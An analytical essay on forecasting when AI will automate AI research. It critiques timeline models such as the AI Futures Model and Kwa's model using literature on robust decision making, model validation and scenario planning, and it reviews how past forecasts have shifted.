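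One commenter on Ord's essay had a distribution close to that, with a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter agreed that people should be uncertain but thought that most of them should still concentrate on early arrival. Fewer people are working on the problem now, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. Early arrival is probably also more dangerous, so the same effort could prevent more harm. Work aimed at early arrival is usually still useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. For example, a safety method that researchers finish in 2027 can still help in 2035, but a student who finishes a PhD in 2031 can't help in 2028.

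This objection is hard to answer with a timeline model, which estimates how likely AI is to arrive in each period but not how much good an extra researcher would do in each. Ord relies on a similar judgement when he gives early arrival extra attention, so he and the commenter mainly disagree about how much extra attention it deserves. The commenter saw one possible exception, which is that work on making a good future better might matter more if AI comes late.

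Another reader doubted that the field was hedging well against AI arriving early. Many researchers work on making AI safe, or on other problems it may cause, and they may not finish in time if AI comes soon. This reader wanted more people to work on delaying AI. That is a useful correction to Ord, because someone can expect AI soon and still be working on a project that would help only if AI came late.

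Ord's definition also drew criticism because AI might be able to take over the world years before or after it doubles the rate of technological progress, and people could argue for years about whether either had happened. Ord agreed that the definition was vague but thought a precise one would be less useful for planning. If forecasters predicted when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, they would have to work out how hard the last few jobs were to automate. Planners would still need to know how that date related to their real deadline for making AI safe or stopping its development. But forecasters who want to be scored need a precise milestone, so a single date is unlikely to work well for both planning and scoring.

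### Searching for futures in which a plan fails

Ord's approach still requires a probability distribution, and people who can't agree on one need another way to compare plans. Steven Bankes developed one at RAND, a US policy research organisation. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) explained that analysts can use a computer model to make predictions if they can test it by experiment. Otherwise, each run only shows what would happen if a particular set of guesses were correct.

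In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1993) thought that the second kind of model was still useful if analysts ran many versions of it and looked for conclusions that held in all of them. He called this exploratory modelling. Its result should be an argument that people can check for themselves. He compared the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work through an argument but doesn't give them a reason to believe it.

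titotal's six curves for AI progress show the difference. They are almost useless as a forecast, but an exploratory modeller could test a plan against all six and then try to improve it for the curves on which it failed.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, turned this idea into a procedure called robust decision making:

1. List the possible plans, the uncertainties that planners can't control, the equations that connect them to outcomes, and the measures by which different people would judge those outcomes.
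2. Simulate each plan in a large number of possible futures.
3. Find the futures in which the most promising plan does badly.
4. Change the plan, or invent a new one, and test it again.
5. When some failures remain, work out how likely they would have to be before a different plan became the better choice.

They judge a plan by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best plan available for that future. If a plan scores 5 where the best one scores 8, its regret is 3. A robust plan has low regret in most futures and by most people's measures.

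They demonstrated the procedure on a problem unrelated to AI, that of keeping economies growing in the twenty-first century without ruining the environment. The outcome depended heavily on how quickly economies grew and how quickly pollution per unit of output fell. They judged results by four measures: the living standards of rich countries and of the whole world, each with and without an allowance for the environment.

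The computer first tested 16 fixed plans, each of which sped up the fall in pollution by a set amount. Every one of them failed badly across a wide range of futures on at least one measure. So the researchers tried plans that could adapt:

| Plan | What governments do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slight Speed-Up | Make pollution per unit of output fall 1 percentage point a year faster | Economies grow much faster than they become cleaner |
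| Crash Effort | Speed up the fall by 2 points in rich countries and 4 in poor ones | Pollution would have fallen quickly anyway, so they waste money |
| No Increase | Set a target for pollution and do whatever it takes to meet it | Cutting pollution is so expensive that poor countries' economies collapse |
| Safety Valve | Set the same target but relax it if the cost exceeds 1% of economic output | Cutting pollution is expensive, and the pollution that remains causes epidemics |

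No Increase had a regret of 13 in its worst future, where it scored −7 and the best plan scored 6. This result led the researchers to add the cost limit that became Safety Valve.

They then tested Safety Valve in 2,278 futures, and it had high regret in 51 of them. Another plan, which set looser targets but enforced them at any cost, did better on average in those 51. To compare the two plans, the researchers asked how likely the bad futures would have to be. Suppose each of the 51 is φ times as likely as each of the other 2,227. If *S* is a plan's average regret in the 2,227 futures and *F* is its average regret in the 51, then:

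expected regret = (2,227 × *S* + φ × 51 × *F*) ÷ (2,227 + φ × 51)

Safety Valve had the lower expected regret unless φ was nearly 10. At φ = 10, the 51 bad futures have a combined probability of about 19% (510 ÷ 2,737). Someone who puts that probability at 1% could therefore agree on the plan with someone who puts it at 10%.

Robust decision making still uses probabilities, but not until the end, when people only have to decide whether one probability is above or below a certain level. This is an advantage if they disagree about many inputs but agree on the answer to that final question.

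The method has limits that would matter for AI. A plan with low regret can still end in disaster if every other plan does too. In Safety Valve's worst future, it scored −10, but even the best plan scored −2. The computer can also test only plans and futures that the model can represent. To guard against this, Lempert and colleagues asked experts to invent surprises, such as an epidemic that doubled death rates for 20 years. Safety Valve mostly survived these, but the test covered only surprises that someone had thought of. Lempert and colleagues also warned that the study was too simple to justify any environmental policy.

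To use this method on AI, analysts would need more than today's timeline models provide:

| What the method needs | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|
| Plans | Carry on as now, pause immediately, or pause when AI reaches a threshold |
| Uncertainties | The doubling time of uplift, the effective compute needed for AC, the difficulty of making AI safe |
| Equations | A takeoff model, plus equations for how each plan changes progress and harm |
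| Measures | Lives lost, economic benefits, concentration of power |

The AI Futures Model covers part of the second and third rows. Analysts could represent a slowdown by reducing the computing power available to the leading company and see how much later AC arrives. But the model doesn't calculate whether the extra time makes AI safer, so it can't show whether the slowdown would be worthwhile.

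### From scenarios to policies

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026) recommends robust decision making to governments preparing for AI emergencies. Governments would start with a broad set of scenarios and list the capabilities they would need in each, as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency already does for other disasters. Since the full list would be far too expensive, they would favour capabilities that help in many futures and cheap protection against the worst ones. They would also agree in advance on signposts, which are observable changes that would prompt them to review the plan. Without such a process, according to the paper, governments may just react to whichever risk is getting attention.

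In AI, the method is still mostly a proposal. Another proposal from 2026 would give policy groups free software that generates tens of thousands of AI futures, but its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. The author also pointed out that a signpost must appear early enough for people to respond. Companies and governments have reasons to keep AI progress secret, so outsiders may not see a signpost until it is already time to act.

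Several groups have written small sets of scenarios by hand. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started with 25 factors that might affect high-stakes decisions about AI. It kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another, such as whether AI could at least triple the speed of AI research and whether the US led China by less than a year. Treating each factor as true or false gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. CFG discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest and revised them with the help of 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland.

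The result was five main scenarios:

- **Plateau:** progress slows and companies stop training much larger models.
- **Big AI:** progress is steady, and a few large companies dominate.
- **Diplomacy:** a serious AI incident slows development.
- **Arms Race:** the US and China back rival projects.
- **Take-off:** AI quickly reaches superintelligence.

CFG considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about every path and the decisions that could lead there. But it still had to judge what was plausible or important. For example, it left out futures in which powerful AI is freely available for download and nobody misuses it on a large scale. It thought these were less useful for policy, though not unlikely. A government that tested an open-release policy on CFG's scenarios alone would see the policy's dangers more clearly than its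 benefits.

Relying on so few scenarios is also risky. Lempert and colleagues tested Slight Speed-Up on three scenarios from an environmental group, and it did well on every measure in all three. In the larger set of futures it often failed badly, sometimes after only a small change in the assumptions. If they had stopped at three scenarios, they would have recommended a plan that wasn't robust.

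But people can't work through every combination by hand. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, describes one study with five factors and 486 combinations, and another with 14 factors and 15,116,544 combinations. The first study avoided the problem by looking at each factor separately, which can give the wrong answer when factors interact. For example, someone may prefer AI to come in 20 years instead of five, but may want its benefits sooner if AI turns out to be easy to make safe. The second study used experts' forecasts to reduce its combinations to four scenarios, so it depended on the kind of judgement that scenario planning is meant to make less important.

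The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has tried to go straight to policies that people will be glad of in most futures. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, were responding to AI company employees who had asked governments to help pace AI development. They were unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, so they looked for preparations that met five criteria. A policy should:

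- affect only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up
- cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a new regulatory system that people are likely to misuse

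For example, they want AI companies to publish more about how far they have automated their own research. The public would then be able to see if automation is slow, and governments would have more warning if it is fast.

Fist and colleagues chose these policies by judgement and didn't calculate regret across simulated futures. Some of their choices would be harder to defend in such a test. For example, they recommend extending the US lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. That could help in many futures, but it could also provoke the arms race that CFG describes. Whether the policy has low regret depends on how likely it is to provoke that race, which people may well disagree about.

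### Agreeing on when to act

People who disagree about when AI will reach a given capability may still agree on what to do when it does. Kokotajlo and Erdil, for example, could both support a rule that companies must take extra precautions once AI can do most of their research. The rule will already be in place when companies need it if Kokotajlo is right, and it will burden them very little if Erdil is right, because it will have no effect for a long time.

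Fist and colleagues similarly suggest that governments decide in advance what level of automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed that level would have reasons to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This plan doesn't require anyone to agree now on when a company will pass that level.

Timeline models can help by defining milestones. AC and SAR name particular stages of automation, and the models show which measurements might reveal that a company is close to reaching one. A shared model can also help rivals plan a slowdown. A company may be willing to slow down only if its competitors do the same, and they can promise this more easily if they all know which event will start the slowdown.

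Scenarios have helped people coordinate before. Lempert and colleagues describe South Africa's four Mont Fleur scenarios, which became popular through speeches and a best-selling book. "Ostrich" stood for a government that tried to keep apartheid going, and "Icarus" for a new government that came to power on promises it couldn't keep. People who had never read the scenarios could use these names to debate the end of apartheid. This is evidence that scenarios can give people a common language, though it doesn't show that they led to better decisions.

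Some researchers hope for similar benefits today. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that using several models and discussing them openly could repair communication between experts, officials and the public. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) aims to turn polarised arguments about AI into work on concrete strategies.

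Milestones only help if people can tell when AI has reached them. Estimates of uplift differ widely. A rule that took effect at 5x would apply if uplift were judged by the latest informal polls of Anthropic's staff, but not if it were judged by METR's earlier study. The parties would have to agree on how to measure uplift as well as on the threshold, and outsiders would need access to the data. The parties would also have to keep each milestone's definition fixed, because a change like the one the AI Futures Project made to SAR could trigger restrictions earlier than some of them expected.

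Sharing a model can also lead everyone to make the same mistake. If every group expects the danger to begin at AC and it begins sooner, none of them will be ready. If they plan with different models, it is more likely that at least one will be. The groups can still agree on a common milestone, as long as some of them keep testing whether the danger could begin before it.

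## What a simulation can show when it cannot be validated

People test a model by comparing its output with the thing it simulates, but nobody has seen an AC. Past data doesn't help much either. Kwa would have liked to check his eight-parameter model against data from before 2026, but he concludes in his note for METR that this is probably not feasible. The model is mainly about how automation speeds up AI research, and there was very little automation before 2025.

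Researchers who simulate groundwater, the climate or warfare often cannot validate their models either. They and philosophers of science have argued for decades about what such models can justify.

### What a good fit leaves open

In the early 1990s, scientists often described their computer models as "verified", including those used to predict whether radioactive waste would escape from a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true.

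Proof is possible in a closed system such as mathematics, where the premises contain everything that affects the answer. A mathematician can prove that the three-input model's formula follows from the assumption that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady pace. But chip supplies, laws, wars and many other things that the formula leaves out affect whether uplift will actually grow that way. Natural systems and AI companies are both open in this sense.

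A good match with the data doesn't show that a model is right, because different models can give the same output. The three-input model gives May 2028 for AC with a present uplift of 2x and a doubling time of five months, but also with an uplift of 3x and a doubling time of about six and a half months. If AC arrives in May 2028, that won't show which inputs were right. Two errors can also cancel out. If the true values were 3x and six and a half months, Kokotajlo would have predicted the right date from two wrong inputs.

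Modellers usually adjust a model's inputs until its output matches past data, which is called calibration. Some hydrologists keep back part of their data to test the calibrated model. Oreskes and colleagues point out that when the test goes badly, the modellers usually adjust the model again, so the test becomes part of the calibration. The AI Futures Model has a similar weakness. Its developers chose its inputs partly to match past speed-ups, so a good fit to the past is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

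Calibrated models can also predict the future badly. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five cases in which researchers later checked such a model's predictions, and none of the models had been accurate. In several cases, the original data covered too short a period to include the full range of conditions. Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast uplift doubles also relies partly on data from a short period, two staff surveys seven months apart.

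Oreskes and colleagues think that successful predictions can partly confirm a model, and that a model is more likely to be sound the more numerous and varied those predictions are. They also say that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis, so AI models are not unusual in being unverifiable. The problem with AI models is that they have so little confirmation, since AC will arrive at most once.

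### A small error in the equations

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, show how much damage a small structural error can do. They imagine a student who wants to forecast how full a pond will be of fish each week. If *r* is the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, the student's model, known as the logistic map, is:

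*r* next week = 4*r*(1 − *r*)

The fish actually follow a slightly different equation:

*r* next week = 0.9 × 4*r*(1 − *r*) + 0.1 × (16/5) × *r*(1 − 2*r*² + *r*³)

For any given *r*, the two equations never differ by more than about 0.005, or half a percent of the pond's capacity, in their forecast for the following week. But the differences add up. If the pond starts 30% full, the two equations give:

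| Week | Student's model | True equation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 5 | 9% | 10% |
| 8 | 45% | 35% |
| 10 | 4% | 35% |

A small mistake in counting the fish at the start would also grow, because the system is chaotic. Forecasters can deal with this by running the model from many slightly different starting points and turning the results into probabilities. Frigg and colleagues did this with 1,024 starting points and sorted the results into 32 ranges. With the true equation, the probabilities remained a good guide to the number of fish. With the student's equation, they were fairly close to the correct ones after two and four weeks, but after eight weeks they hardly overlapped with them, so the student thought that what actually happened was very unlikely.

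Better input values can't fix this, because the student's equation has the wrong form. Frigg and colleagues conclude that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model compromises its ability to give probabilities that people can use to make decisions. They call this the hawkmoth effect, after the butterfly effect, in which a tiny change in starting conditions has large consequences.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that this can happen but usually doesn't. For example, seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached land in 2012, one leading weather model predicted that it would hit New York and another that it would go out to sea. But climate scientists find that small changes to their models usually make little difference to the overall patterns. Nabergall and colleagues don't think a fish-pond example or the mathematical theorems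 Frigg and colleagues cite can show how common the problem is, so they think people have to look at the evidence for each model.

In the AI models, uplift and automation mostly rise smoothly instead of jumping up and down like the number of fish in the pond, so a small error doesn't make the forecast badly wrong within a few steps. But a small error can still matter a great deal when modellers extrapolate far beyond the data.

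The AI Futures Model, for example, has a 105% ceiling on coding automation, which Kwa called somewhat arbitrary. Suppose two S-shaped curves are equally steep, but one levels off at 105% and the other at 100%. If AI can do 40% of coding tasks today, both curves are now rising at almost the same rate. To reach 70%, the curve with the lower ceiling needs only about 6% more growth in the logarithm of effective compute than the other. It needs about 52% more to reach 99%, and it never reaches 100%. Data from before AI could do 70% of the tasks would hardly help anyone choose between the curves.

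A Monte Carlo simulation doesn't account for errors in its equations unless the modellers vary the equations as well as the inputs. If every run uses the same wrong equation, the true date may fall outside the distribution, even if the distribution is wide and comes from a million runs.

### From simulated runs to real probabilities

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) warns against treating results inside a model as results about the world. "Model-land" is the paper's name for an imaginary place where the model's equations are exactly right. The share of runs in which AC arrives before 2030 is the probability of that event in model-land. Anyone who reports it as the real probability assumes that the model's structure is perfect.

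Thompson and Smith describe two ways out of model-land. If forecasters can make the same kind of forecast hundreds of times, as they do with the weather, they can find out how often the model is right. If they can't, as with the climate in 2100, experts have to judge how far to trust the model and say clearly what it leaves out. For example, 90% of climate model results for global temperature in 2100 fell within a certain range, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within it. That judgment raised the estimated chance of a temperature outside the range from 10% to about 33%.

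The AI Futures Project does something similar when it publishes its forecasters' own probabilities alongside the model's output. Publishing both is better than presenting the model's output as a forecast. The value of the adjustment depends on the forecasters' judgement, however, and theirs differed widely in August 2026. Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for AC, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

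| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three work together and use the same model. They nearly agree about how early AC could arrive, but their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. They therefore give a fairly consistent answer to someone deciding whether to prepare for AC in 2027, but not to someone judging whether it might still be missing in 2040.

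Thompson and Smith also worry about what they call a Big Surprise, an event the model can't produce at all. They say such an event invalidates the model's probabilities, so forecasters shouldn't simply update them. The 1.7-fold acceleration of November 2026 wasn't strictly a Big Surprise, because the model could produce it, though with a probability of less than 4%. Keeping only the runs that matched it, as the group did, makes sense if the model is right and something unlikely happened, but the model may instead be wrong.

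Suppose someone was 90% confident in the model's structure beforehand, and thought that if it was wrong, the acceleration had a 30% chance of happening. Using 4% for the model, the probability that the structure is wrong rises from 10% to:

(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 45%

The 30% is only an example, and the acceleration is an uncertain estimate. But if the acceleration was real, the group should have become less confident in the equations it used to interpret it. The simpler extrapolations the group ran at the same time are useful here because they don't depend on those equations.

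Kokotajlo defended the model by saying that he knew of no single method he trusted more. Thompson and Smith reject this kind of argument when a forecast is misleading, because the best available model may still not be good enough. They worked with a network of humanitarian charities that had 72 hours after an alert to decide whether and how to spend emergency money. Weather models could predict a heatwave in Pakistan several days ahead, early enough for the charities to act. For other disasters, Thompson and Smith expected the forecasts to sometimes contain almost no useful information, in which case the charities would do better to rely on something else.

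### Good uses for a bad model

A model may still be useful for something other than forecasting. Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, notes that people can judge a model by how accurately it represents its subject or by its fitness for a purpose. A model of storm surges might be good enough to warn a coastal town about the next 48 hours but useless for designing a sea wall to last a century, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model is valid without naming the purpose. Fitness also depends on who uses the model and how, since an accurate model that takes a month to run can't help someone who must decide within a week.

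The statistician James Hodges went further and looked for uses for models that are bad. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, calls a model bad if data contradict it, if part of it is grossly implausible, or if nobody has data that support or contradict it. He worked at RAND, where many models of combat fitted this description. A bad model can:

- organise data or give people a reason to collect better data
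- run part of an automatic system, if people can measure how well the system works
- support an argument in which the model's errors count against the conclusion
- prompt ideas that people then check in some other way
- help to sell an idea by illustrating it
- train people to behave in a certain way

The most interesting arguments for AI are those in which the model's errors make the conclusion harder to reach. Hodges gives an example from the US Air Force, whose models made failures of aircraft parts look more predictable than they were. This error should favour a supply system that relies on predicting failures, so if a flexible system does better even in the model, it should do better still in reality. The argument works because people know which way the model is wrong.

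Kwa's model, with its deliberately conservative assumptions, looks like this kind of argument. If those assumptions were its only errors, the real date should be earlier than the model's. But some of his other assumptions could make the date too early. He chose a formula for combining labour and computing power that favours earlier dates, though he thought the effect was small. He also assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and that the human workforce would double every year until 2029. If either figure is too high, the real date could be later than his, so the argument only partly succeeds.

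A small model like Kwa's does have an advantage here, because these arguments are easier to make about eight parameters than about 33. Hodges points out that a larger model has more unknown inputs, and people have to show which way each of them might be wrong.

Hodges is stricter about using a bad model to gain insight. Such a model "can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth", so people have to find evidence for its suggestions elsewhere. He proposed, only half seriously, leaving blanks in a set of charts, paying his 15-year-old nephew to fill in numbers, and looking for explanations of the results. This would cost much less than a combat model, and any ideas it produced would need the same checking as the model's.

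P-Zero Research later checked one idea from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. Its evaluation provided some evidence about how quickly AI's research taste improves. The model was useful because it contained an idea that could be checked, even if its dates were wrong.

### Explaining without predicting

Joshua Epstein, who builds simulations of societies, argues in *Why Model?* (2008) that critics of modelling use models too, because anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is using a model they haven't written down. Other people can't inspect an unwritten model's assumptions or see what happens when one of them changes. This is a good reason to write a model down, but it doesn't show that the written model gives better answers, since someone with long experience may have good instincts but be bad at turning them into equations.

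Epstein lists 16 reasons to build a model besides prediction, including explaining events, deciding what data to collect and estimating the range of plausible outcomes. He points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but doesn't let us predict when or where they will occur.

*Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) replies that scientists have long judged explanations partly by their predictions. It also suggests that Epstein was defending simulations against a criticism that didn't threaten them.

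The earthquake example partly supports both sides. Plate tectonics can't predict the date of the next earthquake, but it correctly implies that most earthquakes happen near the edges of plates. A takeoff model could likewise explain how automation speeds up research without giving a reliable date for AC. But a model that is compatible with every possible result explains nothing, so a takeoff model should still imply something people can check, such as how much faster research goes when AI takes over a given share of the work.

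### A separate case for each purpose

A model that works for one purpose may not work for another, so modellers have to justify each use separately. The economist Thomas Schelling built a simple model of a city in which people wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves. The city became sharply segregated. The model showed that segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, but it didn't show that mild preferences had caused segregation in Chicago. Schelling would have needed evidence about Chicago to show that, and much more evidence to predict where its residents would live ten years later.

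The AI modellers claim several purposes, and their evidence suits some of them better than others:

| Purpose | What would justify it | What the modellers have |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast when AC will arrive | A record of predicting similar events | Forecasts of smaller steps, but no AC yet |
| Find the inputs that matter most | Similar answers from different equations | Tests of inputs, mostly within one model |
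| Show why two people disagree | Equations that both people accept | A website where people can enter their own inputs |
| Illustrate a fast takeoff | A coherent story | The *AI 2027* scenario |
| Compare policies | Evidence of how each policy affects progress and harm | Estimates of some effects on progress |

Showing why people disagree is the easiest use of an unvalidated simulation to justify. If Kokotajlo and Lifland accept the same equations, they can swap their values for one input at a time and see which input changes the forecast date most. This works even if the equations are wrong, but it only explains their disagreement about the inputs.

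The most important inputs are hard to identify because they differ between models. The AI Futures Model is very sensitive to how quickly doublings of the time horizon get easier, an input that Kwa's model doesn't have. A funder looking for the most useful measurement to pay for would therefore choose differently depending on the model.

*AI 2027* has more than one purpose. Its authors have compared it to a war game, which can teach people something even if the events in it never happen. The AI Futures Project has also used the scenario's schedule to forecast takeoff. Both uses are reasonable, but forecasting requires evidence that the schedule is a good guide to the future, which a coherent and thought-provoking story doesn't provide.

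Modellers also can't justify a use they don't know about. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that judging data by their fitness for a purpose can fail when different people produce and use them. Wallis's example comes from microbe research, but timeline models have a similar problem, because modellers don't know whether a reader is choosing a degree, an investment or a national policy. Modellers can say which uses they have tested a model for, and readers have to work out whether their own decision is similar enough.

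### Three methods and one number

Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates for AC in August 2026, but said they were still very uncertain.

But all three dates come from the same model. If it overestimates how fast effective compute will grow, all three will be too early by a similar amount and will still agree.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the error in each method's date is the sum of a shared error, with a standard deviation of *s* months, and an error of its own, with a standard deviation of *u* months. If the separate errors are independent of one another and of the shared error, the average of *n* methods has a standard deviation of:

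√(*s*² + *u*²/*n*)

If *s* is 24 months and *u* is 12, a single method has a standard deviation of about 27 months and the average of three methods has one of 25, so adding two methods hardly helps. If the methods shared no error and each still had a standard deviation of 27 months, the average of three would have a standard deviation of about 15.

Comparing the dates doesn't reveal the shared error either. If one method gives March and another gives June, the three-month gap comes entirely from their separate errors, because the shared error moves both dates equally. Close agreement is therefore evidence that *u* is small, but not evidence of the size of *s*.

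Even *u* may be larger than it looks, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three methods and may have unintentionally favoured the same date each time. The time-horizon method is also very flexible, because its date depends heavily on how quickly doublings get easier. Its agreement with the other methods is therefore less impressive than agreement from a method with little room for adjustment.

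The agreement still has some value because the methods use different data: benchmark tasks, employees' estimates of their own speed, and the money customers pay. If METR's tasks were a poor guide to real programming, that wouldn't directly affect the revenue figures. Nobody knew what time horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, which Lifland and colleagues considered a huge weakness of the time-horizon method. They now have two other ways to estimate the effective compute needed, and neither suggests that the original estimate was wildly wrong.

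But all three methods assume that recent trends will continue, and the same AI systems have been driving those trends. For example, if a shortage of training data slowed progress, then time horizons, uplift and revenue would probably fall below trend together.

The group could test the agreement better by having a different person choose the inputs for each method, without seeing the other methods' dates. The forecasters' own dates suggest that the results would then be further apart. In August, Kokotajlo's median for AC was 26 months earlier than Lifland's, although both had access to all three methods.

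### Whether comparing actions requires prediction

People who defend the models as aids to decision often say that the models don't need to predict accurately. A critic can reply that a model too weak for forecasting is also too weak for decisions, because choosing between two actions means predicting what each would do. A government that compares a pause with no pause needs to know what would happen in both cases, and it will observe only one of them.

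The critic is right that decisions need predictions, but they don't always need a date. Sometimes an estimate of how much difference an action would make is enough. Suppose a policy slows AI development so that uplift minus 1 doubles every seven months instead of every five. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the three-input model gives a delay in AC of about eight and a half months. The policy delays AC by about five months if present uplift is 4x, and by about 13 if it is 1.2x. The estimated delay therefore differs by eight months between the two uplift figures, while the date of AC without the policy differs by 20.

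That might be enough for a government that only wants to know whether the policy would gain any time, but if researchers need 10 more months to finish a safety method, the government has to know whether the delay will be 5 months or 13.

Comparisons are more reliable than dates only if the model's errors affect both options in roughly the same way, and structural errors may not. The three-input model, for example, leaves out computing power. If companies kept buying chips during the slowdown, they might progress much faster once it ended, as Kokotajlo feared might happen after a late AC. The policy could then both delay AC and speed up takeoff. A government using the model would see only the delay, whatever input values it tried.

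Exploratory modelling lets analysts test plans under different equations as well as different inputs. They would still need evidence about what policies do, and some of that is easier to get than evidence about AC. For example, they could study how past limits on chip exports affected companies' computing power. They can use the results in a model of a slowdown even if nobody can say when AC will arrive.

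## How the models' predictions have fared

Only one of the dates these forecasters gave for human-level AI has passed. Moravec gave 2010, and he was wrong. The rest of the record consists of smaller predictions, such as those about benchmarks and revenue, and modellers' revisions to their dates. Each row below shows how far one date moved, but the rows aren't comparable with one another because their milestones differ.

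| Model or forecast | Milestone | First median | Later median | Main reason |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Cotra's model, 2020 | Transformative AI | 2050 | 2030 | Crox's newer growth figures, in Davidson's version |
| Davidson's model, 2023 | Artificial general intelligence | 2040 | Late 2020s or early 2030s | Compute and algorithms improved faster than expected |
| First method behind *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 | November 2029 | Corrections to the model |
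| Kokotajlo's forecast, December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | November 2027 | Faster progress in coding, new methods |
| Lifland's forecast, December 2025 | AC | Mid-2032 | January 2030 | Faster progress in coding, new methods |

New data mostly moved the models' predicted dates earlier, while corrections to the models moved them later. Cotra and Davidson both underestimated how fast the measurable inputs to AI would grow. Nobody has yet tested how much effective compute human-level AI needs, so the updated dates could still be badly wrong.

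### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

The AI Futures Project redesigned its model in December 2025, which moved its median forecast for full coding automation three to five years later. The five-year figure assumes superexponential growth in time horizons. With exponential growth, the old model's median was September 2028, about three and a quarter years earlier than the new model's.

Most of this came from changes to the equations and to the forecasts of computing power and staff. The AI Futures Project attributed only about 0.6 years of it to slower growth in time horizons than Lifland's inputs implied. Even that figure depended on the success rate used, since the group had looked only at horizons for 80% success, and Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model, had done well at 50%.

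Kokotajlo expected a slowdown at that time because of how AI companies had been training their models. Since 2024, they had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. He thought they couldn't keep expanding it at the same pace once it took up most of their training compute, so progress would fall back towards its older, slower trend. He considered it plausible but unlikely that time horizons had instead begun their climb towards infinity.

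Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this. It fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. But the slowdown didn't come, and by April 2026 the AI Futures Project had found that time horizons were still on the fast trend. Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved to mid-2028 by then, and it moved to November 2027 in August.

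When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Sixteen months later, his updates had brought him almost back to that date, so someone who had ignored them all would have held nearly the same view. However, the later forecast was for AC, an easier milestone, and Lifland's reasons had changed.

The early end of his distribution hardly moved at all:

| Lifland's forecast for AC | December 2025 | August 2026 |
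|---|---:|---:|
| 10% chance by | Mid-2027 | June 2027 |
| 50% chance by | Mid-2032 | January 2030 |
| 90% chance by | 2085 | October 2070 |

A company deciding whether to prepare for an AC by mid-2027 would have reached the same decision using either forecast, but the two had quite different implications for a student wondering whether programming jobs would last into the 2030s.

### Ahead of schedule and behind it

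In August, Lifland and colleagues compared *AI 2027* with events again and estimated that reality was moving 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario, up from about 65% in their earlier estimate. Takeoff would start in October 2027 at 70% of the scenario's pace and in March 2027 at 90%.

Three months later they judged AI-driven acceleration to be five months ahead of the scenario. Both statements can be true because the first averages over many predictions and the second concerns one of them. The scenario's revenue forecast was also too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Ramez Naam's data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that the length of tasks AI handles in real work has grown much more slowly than in the scenario.

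A single percentage for the pace hides these differences. The speed of research matters more than revenue for forecasting AC, so the November figure, if it is right, deserves more weight than an average.

### What METR measured

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but this figure depends a good deal on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

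METR said the lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow for other reasons. If so, some of the acceleration is only a return to normal growth.

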